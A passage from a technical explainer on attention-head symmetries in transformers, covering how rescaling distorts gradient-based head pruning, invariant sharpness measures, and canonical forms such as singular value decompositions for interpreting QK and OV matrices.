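The main set of 66 audits covers layers of four fine-tuned text classifiers (DistilBERT, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Each audit rescaled the 12 heads of one layer by fixed factors from 0.125 to 10, either on queries and keys or on values and outputs. No prediction changed. Before and after rescaling, Kim picked the three heads with the largest gradients, using 128 examples. In the median audit, the two picks shared only one head. Two random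 picks of 3 heads from 12 would share 0.75 heads on average, so this is close to chance.

Rescaling also increased the average gradient norm by a factor of 2.0 to 3.5, which matters wherever someone compares gradients with a fixed threshold. In differentially private training, for example, the optimiser shrinks an example's gradient if its norm exceeds a limit, so that no single example has too much influence. With the limit set at the median norm before rescaling, rescaling moved a median of 20.8% of the examples across it.

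The median overlap was again 1/3 for GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and an image classifier. It was 1/2 for TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with both RoPE and grouped-query attention. Those two features remove nearly all the rotational freedom of queries and keys, but they do little to make gradient norms reliable.

In a pruning experiment, Kim ranked all 144 heads of an ELECTRA sentiment classifier by gradient norm and removed the lowest 22, once with the original weights and once with rescaled queries and keys. The two lists of removed heads differed in only 4. Accuracy on the validation set was 95.18% before pruning, 50.92% after pruning according to the original weights, and 94.84% after pruning according to the rescaled weights. The task has two classes, so 50.92% is about what guessing would give.

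The list from the original weights included every head in the final layer, and removing the heads on that list ruined the model. An arbitrary rescaling happened to keep two of the final-layer heads off the list, which made the difference. The redundancy explains why the two lists differ, but not why removing the heads with the smallest gradients did so much damage in the first place. The 44-point gap reflects both problems.

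Most gaps were much smaller. When Kim removed the three lowest-ranked heads from a single layer of a GLUE classifier, the choice of scale never changed accuracy by more than 1.47 points. In GPT-2 medium, the largest such gap was between perplexities of 46.92 and 50.09, compared with 46.75 for the full model. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

### Scores that survive rescaling

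Kim tested three alternatives to the raw gradient norm on the same 66 audits:

- **Ablation.** Remove a head's output and measure how much the model's outputs change. This is the most direct measure, and it is the same in every basis, but it needs an extra pass through the model for each head.
- **Path normalisation.** Multiply the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient. One grows by the factor $c$ and the other shrinks by it, so $c$ cancels.
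- **Balancing.** Before computing gradients, rescale each pair of matrices so that both have the same norm. For queries and keys, this means using $c = \sqrt{\|W_K\| / \|W_Q\|}$.

All three gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in every audit. Balancing also produced identical pruning lists in all 14 audits that ranked the heads of a whole GLUE classifier. This follows from the algebra, so the experiments mainly confirm that rounding errors don't change the results.

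Two balanced versions of a model will always lose the same heads, but as Kim points out, this agreement does not make the choice a good one, since the model could still need those heads.

Path normalisation and balancing also survive rotations, since they use only norms. Neither survives a shear or an uneven stretch. For the full group of invertible changes, Kim derives a fourth score. Let $Z$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the QK matrix, and let $\Pi_Q$ and $\Pi_K$ be the projections onto the 64-dimensional subspaces of the residual stream that the queries and keys read from. The score is

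$$\left\| \Pi_Q Z + Z\, \Pi_K - \Pi_Q Z\, \Pi_K \right\|_F .$$

The score measures the part of $Z$ that we can act on by changing the head's query and key weights. Every term in the formula is invariant, so the score is too. We can compute it from the ordinary weight gradients by inverting two 64 by 64 matrices. The derivation assumes that the weights affect the loss only through their product, so in a model with RoPE it applies to values and outputs but not to queries and keys. The score is also a single number for the whole head, so it can't rank dimensions within the head. It is supported by a proof but wasn't tested in the head-pruning experiments, which used only balancing and ablation as remedies.

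### How much of this happens without deliberate rescaling?

The scales in the main audits differ by a factor of 80 between heads, and Kim describes them as deliberately adversarial. Ordinary models are much better balanced. In eight public checkpoints, equalising the norms within each pair required scales of only 0.837 to 1.077. The scales for queries and keys were even closer to 1, ranging from 0.918 to 1.055.

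When gradient steps are very small, training keeps the difference $\|W_Q\|^2 - \|W_K\|^2$ constant, so if $W_Q$ and $W_K$ start out small and balanced, they stay nearly balanced. Kim tracked the imbalance while fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The median and maximum imbalance didn't change in the first three decimal places.

The mildest scales in the experiments, from 0.5 to 2, reduced the average top-three overlap on DistilBERT to 0.787, compared with 0.512 for the strongest scales. On the other classifiers, the averages were between 0.556 and 0.736. The next table shows how these mild scales affect pruning when values and outputs are rescaled. Each gap is the difference between a model pruned according to the original weights and one pruned according to the rescaled weights.

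| Model and task | Before pruning | Gap after removing the lowest 15% of heads | Gap after removing the highest 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, sentiment (SST-2) | 94.04% | 0.46 points | 0.57 points |
| RoBERTa, question answering (QNLI) | 92.68% | 0.40 points | 18.47 points |
| RoBERTa, paraphrases (MRPC) | 91.18% | 17.89 points | 7.35 points |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-10) | 98.51% | 0.24 points | 4.35 points |
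| GPT-2 medium, text prediction | perplexity 46.75 | 0.84 | 8.68 |
| GPT-2 large, text prediction | perplexity 45.07 | 0.04 | 18.27 |

Pruning a model to make it smaller means removing the lowest-ranked heads. In five of the six cases, mild rescaling changed the lists of heads but hardly affected the result of pruning. In the sixth, the paraphrase task, it changed the result by almost 18 points. Removing the highest-ranked heads instead tests whether they are really the important ones, and rescaling often makes a large difference to the result of that test.

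A decision that changes under mild scaling won't necessarily change under the imbalance already present in ordinary checkpoints, although Kim argues that it will. Even the mild scales go well beyond that imbalance. If a head's query and key gradients are equally large, a scale of 2 raises their joint norm by 46%, while a scale of 0.837 raises it by only 3%. Even if one gradient is negligible, the norm changes by at most 100% and about 20%, respectively. Natural imbalance can reorder heads whose scores are close, but probably not many others.

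Kim came closest to a direct test by pruning the paraphrase classifier in four rounds, recomputing the gradients each time. Removing 28 low-ranked heads from the unmodified public checkpoint left accuracy at 89.22%. Balancing the checkpoint first gave 88.24%, a difference of 4 examples out of 408. Removing high-ranked heads instead gave 68.63% with or without balancing, and 82.11% with the strongest rescaling.

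So this symmetry probably distorts raw gradient norms only slightly in a newly trained model. The risk is greater if another tool has already rewritten the weights. Some compression methods rescale or rotate a model's weights to make them easier to store, without changing the model's function, and a later pruning step would then compute its gradients in the new basis.

All of these head experiments use scaling, not rotation. A rotation would not have changed the results, because under a change of basis by an invertible matrix $G$, Kim's formula for the joint gradient norm depends on $G$ only through $GG^\top$, which is the identity for every rotation. The experiments are therefore evidence about the larger group $GL(n)$, not that rotational redundancy in particular distorts gradients. Rotations make readings of individual dimensions unreliable. Kim tested matrices that mix dimensions only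 on factorised classifier layers outside attention, where the average effect of deleting a dimension changed by a factor of between 0.91 and 1.53.

### Sharpness

Sharpness measures how much the loss rises when we perturb a model's weights slightly. According to an old and disputed hypothesis, models in flat regions, where the loss rises slowly, generalise better, meaning that their performance drops less on new data. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) note that researchers have found little or no correlation between sharpness and generalisation in transformers, and suspect that the usual sharpness measures fail because they ignore the symmetries of attention.

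If the one-dimensional head from the first section, with query weight $a$ and key weight $b$, has loss $\frac{1}{2}(ab - 6)^2$, every point on the orbit $ab = 6$ is a perfect solution. A common measure of sharpness, the trace of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives), equals $a^2 + b^2$ at these solutions. This is 13 at $(2, 3)$, 37 at $(6, 1)$ and more than 3,600 at $(60, 0.1)$, so we can make the same function look as sharp as we like.

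The Hessian also has an eigenvalue of zero at each of these points, because the loss doesn't change as we move along the orbit. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about networks with one hidden layer, where some of the flat directions come from how we write the function down, not from the function itself. GPT-2's attention heads alone have 1,179,648 such directions.

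One remedy, adaptive sharpness, perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. This works for the one-dimensional head, where changing $a$ and $b$ by given percentages always has the same effect on $ab$. Da Silva and colleagues point out that in larger heads, adaptive sharpness accounts for the scaling of individual coordinates but not for the rest of the symmetry group.

Adaptive sharpness also introduces a new problem: unlike ordinary sharpness, it changes under rotation, because it depends on the size of individual weights. For the query $(3, 1)$ and key $(2, -1)$ used earlier, with a squared-error loss whose minimum is at a score of 5, the ordinary trace is 15 in every rotated basis. The adaptive trace is twice the sum of the squared contributions of the two dimensions, which is $2(6^2 + 1^2) = 74$. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, the contributions become 3 and 2, and the adaptive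 trace falls to 26.

Da Silva and colleagues propose to measure sharpness on the quotient space, in which each orbit counts as a single point. Their measure, geodesic sharpness, differs from the ordinary kind in three ways. It ignores the part of a perturbation that runs along the orbit. It measures the size of what remains in a way that doesn't depend on the basis. For changes $\Delta_Q$ and $\Delta_K$ to the query and key weights, one suitable squared length is

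$$\text{tr}\!\left( (W_Q W_Q^\top)^{-1} \Delta_Q \Delta_Q^\top \right) + \text{tr}\!\left( (W_K W_K^\top)^{-1} \Delta_K \Delta_K^\top \right).$$

If we multiply $W_Q$ and $\Delta_Q$ by the same invertible matrix, the matrix cancels. The perturbations follow geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in a curved space. For the one-dimensional head, the squared length is $(\delta_a / a)^2 + (\delta_b / b)^2$, and only perturbations that change $a$ and $b$ by the same percentage count.

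The geodesics for attention have no simple formula, so da Silva and colleagues approximate them. With only the first-order term, the approximation reduces to existing adaptive measures, and they find that the higher-order terms are essential for recovering a correlation with generalisation. When they include those terms, they report strong correlations for large vision transformers and language models, exceeding any earlier results they know of.

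This supports the idea that symmetry was hiding a real relationship, but removing the symmetry does not determine which sharpness to measure. Many ways of measuring length are invariant, and they lead to different kinds of sharpness. Da Silva and colleagues use two, and work both out exactly for a simple linear model whose coefficients $\beta$ are products of pairs of weights. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and of unit size, and let $\beta_*$ be the best coefficients. The first sharpness is proportional to $\|\beta - \beta_*\|$, the distance from the best solution. In the second, for small perturbations, each coefficient's error is also multiplied by the coefficient itself, so errors in small coefficients hardly count. Da Silva and colleagues compare choosing between them to choosing a preconditioner in optimisation, where several options can be reasonable.

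A correlation also doesn't tell us why flatness should help. Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, gives a theoretical argument. It defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on the quotient space (so a low value means a flat region) and considers models that fit their training data perfectly under a squared-error loss. The argument has three steps:

1. If stochastic gradient descent is stable near such a solution, the quotient flatness is at most $2B/\eta$, where $B$ is the number of examples per step and $\eta$ is the learning rate.
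2. Low quotient flatness limits how strongly the model's output reacts, on average, to small changes in the training inputs.
3. If new data lie close enough to the training data, a model that reacts weakly to such changes will also do well on them.

The second step relates a property of the weights to the gradient with respect to the input, which depends only on the function the model computes. When that property is ordinary flatness, the relation is hard to interpret, because rescaling the weights can change the flatness without changing this gradient.

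Miyagawa checked the mathematics of the first step on a network without attention, which had 10 hidden neurons and was trained on 25 examples. Of the 27 combinations of learning rate and batch size, 11 were stable, and all 11 satisfied the bound. The theorem also assumes that gradient descent takes its steps in the quotient space. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't, since a stretched head learns at a different speed from the original. It's therefore unclear how well the bound applies to transformers as people train them.

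### Circuits

Much of mechanistic interpretability doesn't depend on the redundancy, including much of the work on circuits, which are groups of connected heads and MLP layers that together carry out a task. For example, an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will come next. Researchers can establish this using only invariants. They can examine the head's attention pattern, remove the head to see what the model loses, and check that its OV matrix copies the tokens it attends to. To see how the head finds the right position, they can multiply its QK matrix by the OV matrix of an earlier head that supplies the information.

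Gradients with respect to the input are also reliable. When Kim rescaled all the heads of the image classifier, the pixel gradients barely changed direction, with a cosine similarity to the originals of at least 0.99998 for every image tested.

The redundancy only makes descriptions of what happens inside head space unreliable, such as a claim that the 12th coordinate of a head's keys encodes whether a noun is plural. A claim about a direction in head space can survive if we restate it in terms of the residual stream. Suppose the combination $u^\top q$ of a head's query coordinates tracks some property of the text. In another basis, the numbers in $u$ would be different. But $u^\top q = (W_Q^\top u)^\top x$, so the head is taking the dot product of the residual stream $x$ with the vector $W_Q^\top u$, which stays the same if we transform $u$ to match the new basis.

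## How can a head be read without choosing an arbitrary basis?

We can read a trained head in two ways that don't depend on where on its orbit training stopped. We can study only the QK and OV matrices, which are the same at every point of the orbit, or we can move the head to one agreed point, a canonical form, and study its factors there. Neither changes what the model computes. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach when aligning separately trained models, and treats the QK and OV matrices as a head's canonical representation.

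### Reading the products through tokens

The rows and columns of a QK matrix correspond to coordinates of the residual stream, which are hard to interpret themselves. Elhage and colleagues translate them into tokens. They use the embedding matrix $W_E$, which turns a token into a residual-stream vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the final vector into logits, the numbers from which the model computes the probability of each next token. In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, each head then has two tables:

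$$W_E^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_U W_O W_V W_E .$$

The first gives the attention score between any two tokens. The second shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another. Together they describe patterns of three tokens. For example, a head at the word "in" may attend back to "keep" and make "mind" more likely.

The tables can also predict mistakes. Suppose the same head helps complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Because the first table doesn't involve the next word and the second doesn't involve the current one, the head must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights of their small models.

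With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so it has to be summarized. Elhage and colleagues mainly wanted to detect copying, where attending to a token makes that token more likely to come next. They used the eigenvalues of the second table. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scale. A positive eigenvalue therefore indicates a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mostly copied, which matched what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables.

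We can find these eigenvalues from the 64 by 64 matrix $W_V W_E W_U W_O$, which has the same eigenvalues as the full table, apart from zeros. A change of basis turns this small matrix into $S (W_V W_E W_U W_O) S^{-1}$, which has different entries but the same eigenvalues.

Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but they don't prove that every token copies itself. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 3 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

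has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet the second token lowers its own logit by 1. The attention table has a different problem. Since the softmax cancels any constant added to all of a query token's scores, we can compare the entries for one query token with each other, but not directly with those for another.

In later layers, the residual stream also contains the outputs of earlier layers, so tables of tokens are incomplete. *Attention feature tables in Gemma 2 residual streams*, a LessWrong post, replaces the tokens with features for the heads in layer 13. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The post uses a dictionary of about 16,000 features from the layer before.

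### What the training objective does to QK matrices

We can also measure some properties of a QK matrix directly. If the matrix is symmetric, the score from token $i$ to token $j$ equals the score from $j$ to $i$. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) argues that how symmetric the matrix becomes depends on the training objective.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the QK matrix is a weighted sum of matrices $x_i x_j^\top$, one for each token $i$ that the model predicts with the help of token $j$. In bidirectional training, the model fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides, so $i$ can help to predict $j$ and $j$ can help to predict $i$. Such a pair contributes

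$$\beta_{ij}\, x_i x_j^\top + \beta_{ji}\, x_j x_i^\top ,$$

which is symmetric if the two weights are equal. Saponati and colleagues assume that they are roughly equal. Models like BERT predict only 15% to 30% of the tokens in a text, so many pairs contribute only one of the two terms, and the paper estimates that about a quarter of the updates are symmetric. In next-token training, a later token never helps to predict an earlier one. Saponati and colleagues derive that this should give a few columns of the matrix unusually large norms. Columns belong to the token that the head attends to, so a few of that token's coordinates would have a large influence on the score.

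To measure symmetry, we can split a matrix $M$ into a symmetric part $M_s = \frac{1}{2}(M + M^\top)$ and an antisymmetric part $M_n = \frac{1}{2}(M - M^\top)$ and compare their sizes:

$$s = \frac{\|M_s\|^2 - \|M_n\|^2}{\|M\|^2} = \frac{\text{tr}(MM)}{\|M\|^2} .$$

This is 1 for a symmetric matrix, $-1$ for an antisymmetric one and close to 0 for a large random one. (The paper's formula has an extra factor of 2, which contradicts the range the paper gives but doesn't affect comparisons between models.) A second score, directionality, compares rows and columns with unusually large norms and is negative if the columns dominate. The table shows medians over layers for some of the models that Saponati and colleagues examined.

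| Model | Training | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | bidirectional | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | bidirectional | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | bidirectional | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| LLaMA2-7B | next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| LLaMA2-13B | next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA2-70B | next token | 0.02 | −0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

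The difference between BERT and GPT-2 is large, but architecture probably explains part of the pattern. ModernBERT uses RoPE and is hardly more symmetric than LLaMA2-13B. Among the LLaMA2 models, only the 70B model, whose heads share keys, scores near zero. Mistral-7B's heads also share keys. Saponati and colleagues ran a more convincing test by training the same 12-layer architecture with both objectives. On all three datasets, the bidirectional version became more symmetric and the next-token version more directional.

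The directionality scores of public models are less consistent. The most negative score, $-0.79$, belongs to a very small BERT, and LLaMA3-8B appears twice in the paper's table, once with $-0.65$ and once with $0.01$. Directionality also depends on the basis of the residual stream, because rotating the stream mixes the columns, while the symmetry score does not change under rotation.

Both scores describe the sum of the QK matrices of all heads in a layer. This sum is an invariant, but no head uses it to compute attention. If one head had the matrix $M$ and another had $M^\top$, their sum would be perfectly symmetric even if neither matrix was. We can therefore learn something from the scores about how training shapes a layer, but little about any particular head.

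Saponati and colleagues also tried starting bidirectional training with $W_K = W_Q$, which makes the QK matrix symmetric. For a 4-layer model trained on Wikipedia, this lowered the final loss from 0.984 with the usual initialisation to 0.812, and the model reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% fewer epochs. For a 12-layer model, the final loss fell only from 0.256 to 0.247, and reaching the ordinary model's final loss took 20% fewer epochs. On a smaller dataset of online comments, the 12-layer model did slightly worse than with the usual initialisation.

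### A canonical form from singular values

To talk about single dimensions of a head, we need a basis. The singular value decomposition provides one. It writes the QK matrix as

$$W_Q^\top W_K = U \Sigma V^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top ,$$

where the $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the two sets of perpendicular unit vectors and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are in descending order. The attention score between tokens $x$ and $y$, before division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, is then

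$$\sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x)(v_k \cdot y) .$$

Each term is an invariant that checks for one direction in the query token and one in the key token.

We can find the canonical weights without ever building the 768 by 768 product:

1. Decompose the two factors separately, as $W_Q^\top = U_Q \Sigma_Q V_Q^\top$ and $W_K^\top = U_K \Sigma_K V_K^\top$.
2. Compute the 64 by 64 matrix $C = \Sigma_Q V_Q^\top V_K \Sigma_K$.
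3. Decompose it as $C = P \Sigma N^\top$. The vectors we want are the columns of $U = U_Q P$ and $V = U_K N$.
4. Split the singular values evenly by setting $W_Q' = \Sigma^{1/2} U^\top$ and $W_K' = \Sigma^{1/2} V^\top$.
5. Do the same for values and outputs. If $W_O W_V = A \Lambda B^\top$, set $W_O' = A \Lambda^{1/2}$ and $W_V' = \Lambda^{1/2} B^\top$.

The forum post *Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* uses the small matrix $C$ to calculate singular values for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B, whose residual stream has 16,384 dimensions.

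For a small example, take a two-dimensional residual stream, a two-dimensional head space and the QK matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -3 \\ 3 & -5 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Its singular values are 8 and 2. Its singular vectors are $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ on the query side, and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ on the key side. Multiplying the first vector on each side by $\sqrt{8}$ and the second by $\sqrt{2}$ gives the last row of the table. The other rows show two sets of weights that training could have produced for the same head. The last two columns are for a query token $x = (1, 1)$ and a key token $y = (1, -1)$.

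| Version | Rows of $W_Q$ | Rows of $W_K$ | Sum of squares | Contributions to the score | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (5, −3), (3, −5) | 70 | 8 and 8 | 16 |
| Second | (1, 2), (0, 1) | (5, −3), (−7, 1) | 90 | 24 and −8 | 16 |
| Canonical | (2, 2), (1, −1) | (2, −2), (1, 1) | 20 | 16 and 0 | 16 |

Steps 1 to 4 turn each of the first two versions into the third. The even split minimizes the sum of squares, which leaves only the rotation undetermined. Requiring the rows of each matrix to be perpendicular fixes the rotation.

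Even then, we can flip the signs of $u_k$ and $v_k$ together, so a head with 64 different singular values has $2^{64}$ equally good versions on the query-key side. A convention such as making the largest entry of each $u_k$ (in absolute value) positive removes this choice of signs. Equal singular values are a more serious problem, because we can rotate the corresponding directions in any way, as long as we apply the same rotation to the queries and the keys.

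Singular values that are almost equal cause trouble too. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1.005 & 0.005 \\ 0.005 & 1.005 \end{pmatrix}$$

have the same singular values and nearly the same entries, but their singular vectors differ by 45 degrees. A tiny change to the weights, or even a rounding error, can turn the axes in this way. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, a tool for extracting singular vectors, comes with a warning that numerical instability makes results inconsistent across devices. When singular values are close together, it is safer to interpret the subspace that their vectors span.

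TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability research, can also rewrite a whole model in this way. The option, `refactor_factored_attn_matrices` in the `transformer_lens.weight_processing` module, is off by default, and its documentation describes it as experimental. It splits the singular values evenly between queries and keys, but puts all the value-output singular values into $W_V$, so the mixed value vector has the same length as the vector that the head writes to the residual stream. The result differs from that of step 5 only in the scale of each axis, and a researcher could reasonably prefer either.

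TransformerLens treats query and key biases as an extra column of the weights and decomposes the larger matrix, so the resulting directions generally differ from those of the weights alone. With grouped-query attention, we can decompose each head's QK matrix separately, but we can't store all the canonical forms in the original architecture, because each head would need its own basis for the shared keys.

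### Evidence that singular directions carry meaning

The canonical form is useful only if its axes correspond to something the model represents. Early evidence that they do came from the OV matrix. According to the *Spectral taxonomy* post, Millidge and Black showed in 2022 that this matrix's singular vectors are interpretable with the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. In a comment on this kind of work, Brown reported that the top singular direction was systematically less interpretable than others. In an image classifier, for instance, it tended to encode a fur or hair texture common to many classes.

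Later work moved from looking at directions to intervening on them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) summarises two examples. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found that heads in different layers communicate through low-dimensional subspaces given by singular vectors. Ahmad and colleagues (2025) found that one head can carry out several independent computations, which they could switch on or off by intervening along individual singular directions. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding low-dimensional features that are written by earlier parts of a model and cause a head to attend where it does.

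To study why a matrix decomposition should find a model's features, Franco and colleagues used a toy model whose features they could see directly. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions and had one attention head, which should attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 40 relevant features matched singular vectors, and the more important pairs had larger singular values.

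Two processes produced this result. The singular vectors turned towards the features that mattered most for attention, while the features became perpendicular to each other because overlap made it harder for the model to reconstruct its input.

In a real language model, nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested an indirect prediction. If singular vectors match features, and a head attends to a token because of only a few features, then only a few terms of the sum over $k$ should be large. They tested this on indirect object identification. Given a text such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". For each head known to take part in this task, they subtracted the average score of the other tokens from the score of the attended token, then decomposed the difference into its singular terms.

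In Pythia-160M, a small language model with public checkpoints from throughout training, the terms became more concentrated as training progressed. By the end, one to four singular directions were typically enough to account for the head's preference. A few directions were also enough for most of the heads in GPT-2, over 128 versions of the task. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values, so the concentration was not simply due to a few large singular values. The concentration also disappeared when Franco and colleagues randomly rotated the two sets of singular vectors but kept the singular values the same.

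This is good evidence that the heads have learned something specific, but weaker evidence for the singular basis. The random rotations change the QK matrix, so the resulting head computes something else. A more direct comparison would keep the head's function, rotate only its balanced weights, and test whether the terms are more concentrated in the singular basis than in other bases of the same head.

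The count of directions can also be misleading when large terms cancel. It is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total, so if the terms are 6, 5 and $-7$, the total is 4 and the count is 1, although all three are large. Franco and colleagues used a second measure of concentration that doesn't have this weakness, and it showed the same trend during Pythia's training.

### When a unique basis is the wrong one

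Singular vectors are always perpendicular, while a model's features may overlap. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream has the features $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, and a head compares tokens on both, so that its QK matrix is $aa^\top + bb^\top$. The singular values are 1.6 and 0.4, and the singular vectors point along $a + b$ and $a - b$. The decomposition is unique apart from signs, but neither singular vector is a feature. The first has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with both features, so a researcher might well mistake it for a single feature that the head uses.

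Overlap matters even if a head detects only one pair of features. Franco and colleagues prove that in this case the trained singular vector on the query side is proportional to $(XX^\top)^{-1} x_1$, where $x_1$ is the feature to detect and the columns of $X$ are all the features that occur in query tokens. If those features are $a$ and $b$ and the head should detect $a$, the formula gives the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$. This is perpendicular to $b$, so $b$ can't trigger the head, but its cosine similarity with $a$ is only 0.8. The singular vector, which is the best direction for detecting $a$, therefore differs from the direction in which the model writes $a$.

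How much this matters depends on how unevenly the features are spread. Franco and colleagues used sparse autoencoder dictionaries to estimate the unevenness in GPT-2, then imposed similar amounts on the toy model. The average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 even near the top of that range. Multiplying the singular vectors by $XX^\top$ improved the match, but this requires some knowledge of the features. The experiments also involve only one head, whereas many heads in a real model read from the same residual stream, and one arrangement of features can't suit them all.

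A second problem is that singular values do not depend on which inputs occur. A direction with a large $\sigma_k$ contributes nothing if no token has a component along $u_k$. If every key token has the same component along $v_k$, the direction adds the same amount to all scores, and the softmax cancels it. This may help explain why small singular values often mattered most in Pythia.

We can correct for this by using data. Let $C_x$ and $C_y$ be the covariance matrices of the query and key tokens in a sample of text. The singular values of

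$$C_x^{1/2}\, W_Q^\top W_K\, C_y^{1/2}$$

then measure how much each direction makes the scores vary on that text. The result is still independent of the basis in head space, but it now depends on the choice of text.

The ordinary singular value decomposition assumes that lengths and angles in the residual stream are meaningful, so its results depend on how the residual stream is scaled. For example, we can leave LayerNorm's gains separate or multiply them into $W_Q$ and $W_K$, as TransformerLens does by default, and the two QK matrices have different singular vectors. A paper that reports singular directions should therefore specify which matrix it decomposed.

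### Explaining a score by pairs of features

Another approach is to give up perpendicular directions and use features directly. If a query token is a sum of features, $x = \sum_i f_i w_i$, and a key token is $y = \sum_j g_j w_j$, the score splits exactly into pairs:

$$x^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, y = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j \left( w_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K w_j \right) .$$

The number in brackets measures how strongly the head responds to feature $i$ in the query token together with feature $j$ in the key token. This number is an invariant. The features may overlap and outnumber the dimensions. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses interactions between features to explain attention patterns, and adds these interactions to attribution graphs, which trace how features influence a model's output.

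The explanation is limited by the quality of the features. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces the residual stream perfectly, and the part it misses also contributes to the score. A dictionary of 16,000 features has more than 250 million possible pairs, although only a few features are active in any one token.

One could instead learn the pairs from the queries and keys themselves. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes preliminary experiments with QK diagonalization, which trains one set of features on a head's queries and another on its keys, and allows query feature $i$ to interact only with key feature $i$. The singular value decomposition has the same form, but it is limited to 64 perpendicular pairs and isn't optimized to keep the number of active pairs small.

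About 1,000 pairs accounted for nearly all of the head's behaviour. All of them were involved in induction, some in specific kinds such as induction on surnames or on syllables starting with C or K. However, Jermyn and colleagues had difficulty reproducing the head's attention patterns to within a normalised squared error of about 0.25 while using far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. They suspected that single directions were too simple, and moved on to features with several dimensions.

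This does not necessarily contradict the one to four singular directions that Franco and colleagues found. They looked at heads and tokens already known to matter for one narrow task, while Jermyn and colleagues tried to reproduce complete attention patterns. A head could rely on a few directions for each task and still need many in total.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also allows components with several dimensions. It divides the joint query-key space into interpretable low-rank components. In large language models, it finds components for semantic categories and for binding, which links pieces of information that belong together.

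All of these methods can miss features that are spread over several heads. In an 18-layer model, Jermyn and colleagues trained a dictionary of features that attention moves from one token to another. When they limited each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features were harder to interpret. Even a perfect basis for each head would only partly explain features that are spread over several heads.

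### Heads that use RoPE

In a model with RoPE, a head has a different QK matrix, $W_Q^\top R(\tau) W_K$, for each distance $\tau$ between tokens. The plain product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is still an invariant, but it describes only a token's attention to itself. Saponati and colleagues and the *Spectral taxonomy* post both use this product for RoPE models such as LLaMA and Mistral.

This can be quite misleading. Take a head with a single plane, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are both the identity. At distance 0, its QK matrix is the identity, with a symmetry score of 1. At a distance where RoPE turns the plane by 90 degrees, the matrix is

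$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a symmetry score of $-1$. A symmetry score near zero for $W_Q^\top W_K$ therefore tells us little about how such a model treats tokens that are further apart.

A complete description is possible, but it takes more than one matrix. Let $W_{Q,m}$ and $W_{K,m}$ be the two rows of the query and key weights that belong to plane $m$. We can write RoPE's turn of this plane as $\cos(\tau\theta_m) I + \sin(\tau\theta_m) J$. The QK matrix at distance $\tau$ is then

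$$\sum_{m=1}^{32} \left( \cos(\tau\theta_m)\, W_{Q,m}^\top W_{K,m} + \sin(\tau\theta_m)\, W_{Q,m}^\top J\, W_{K,m} \right) .$$

These 64 matrices, each of rank at most 2, determine the head's scores at every distance. They are also invariant under the changes of basis that RoPE still allows, one rotation and one scale per plane, because these changes commute with $J$.

The same idea gives a canonical form. In each plane, we choose the scale so that the query and key weights have equal norms, then rotate the plane until its two query rows are perpendicular, with the longer one first. This fixes each plane's basis up to a half turn, unless the two rows have the same length. But this form can't mix different planes, so a feature that the head reads through several frequencies is still spread over many coordinates.

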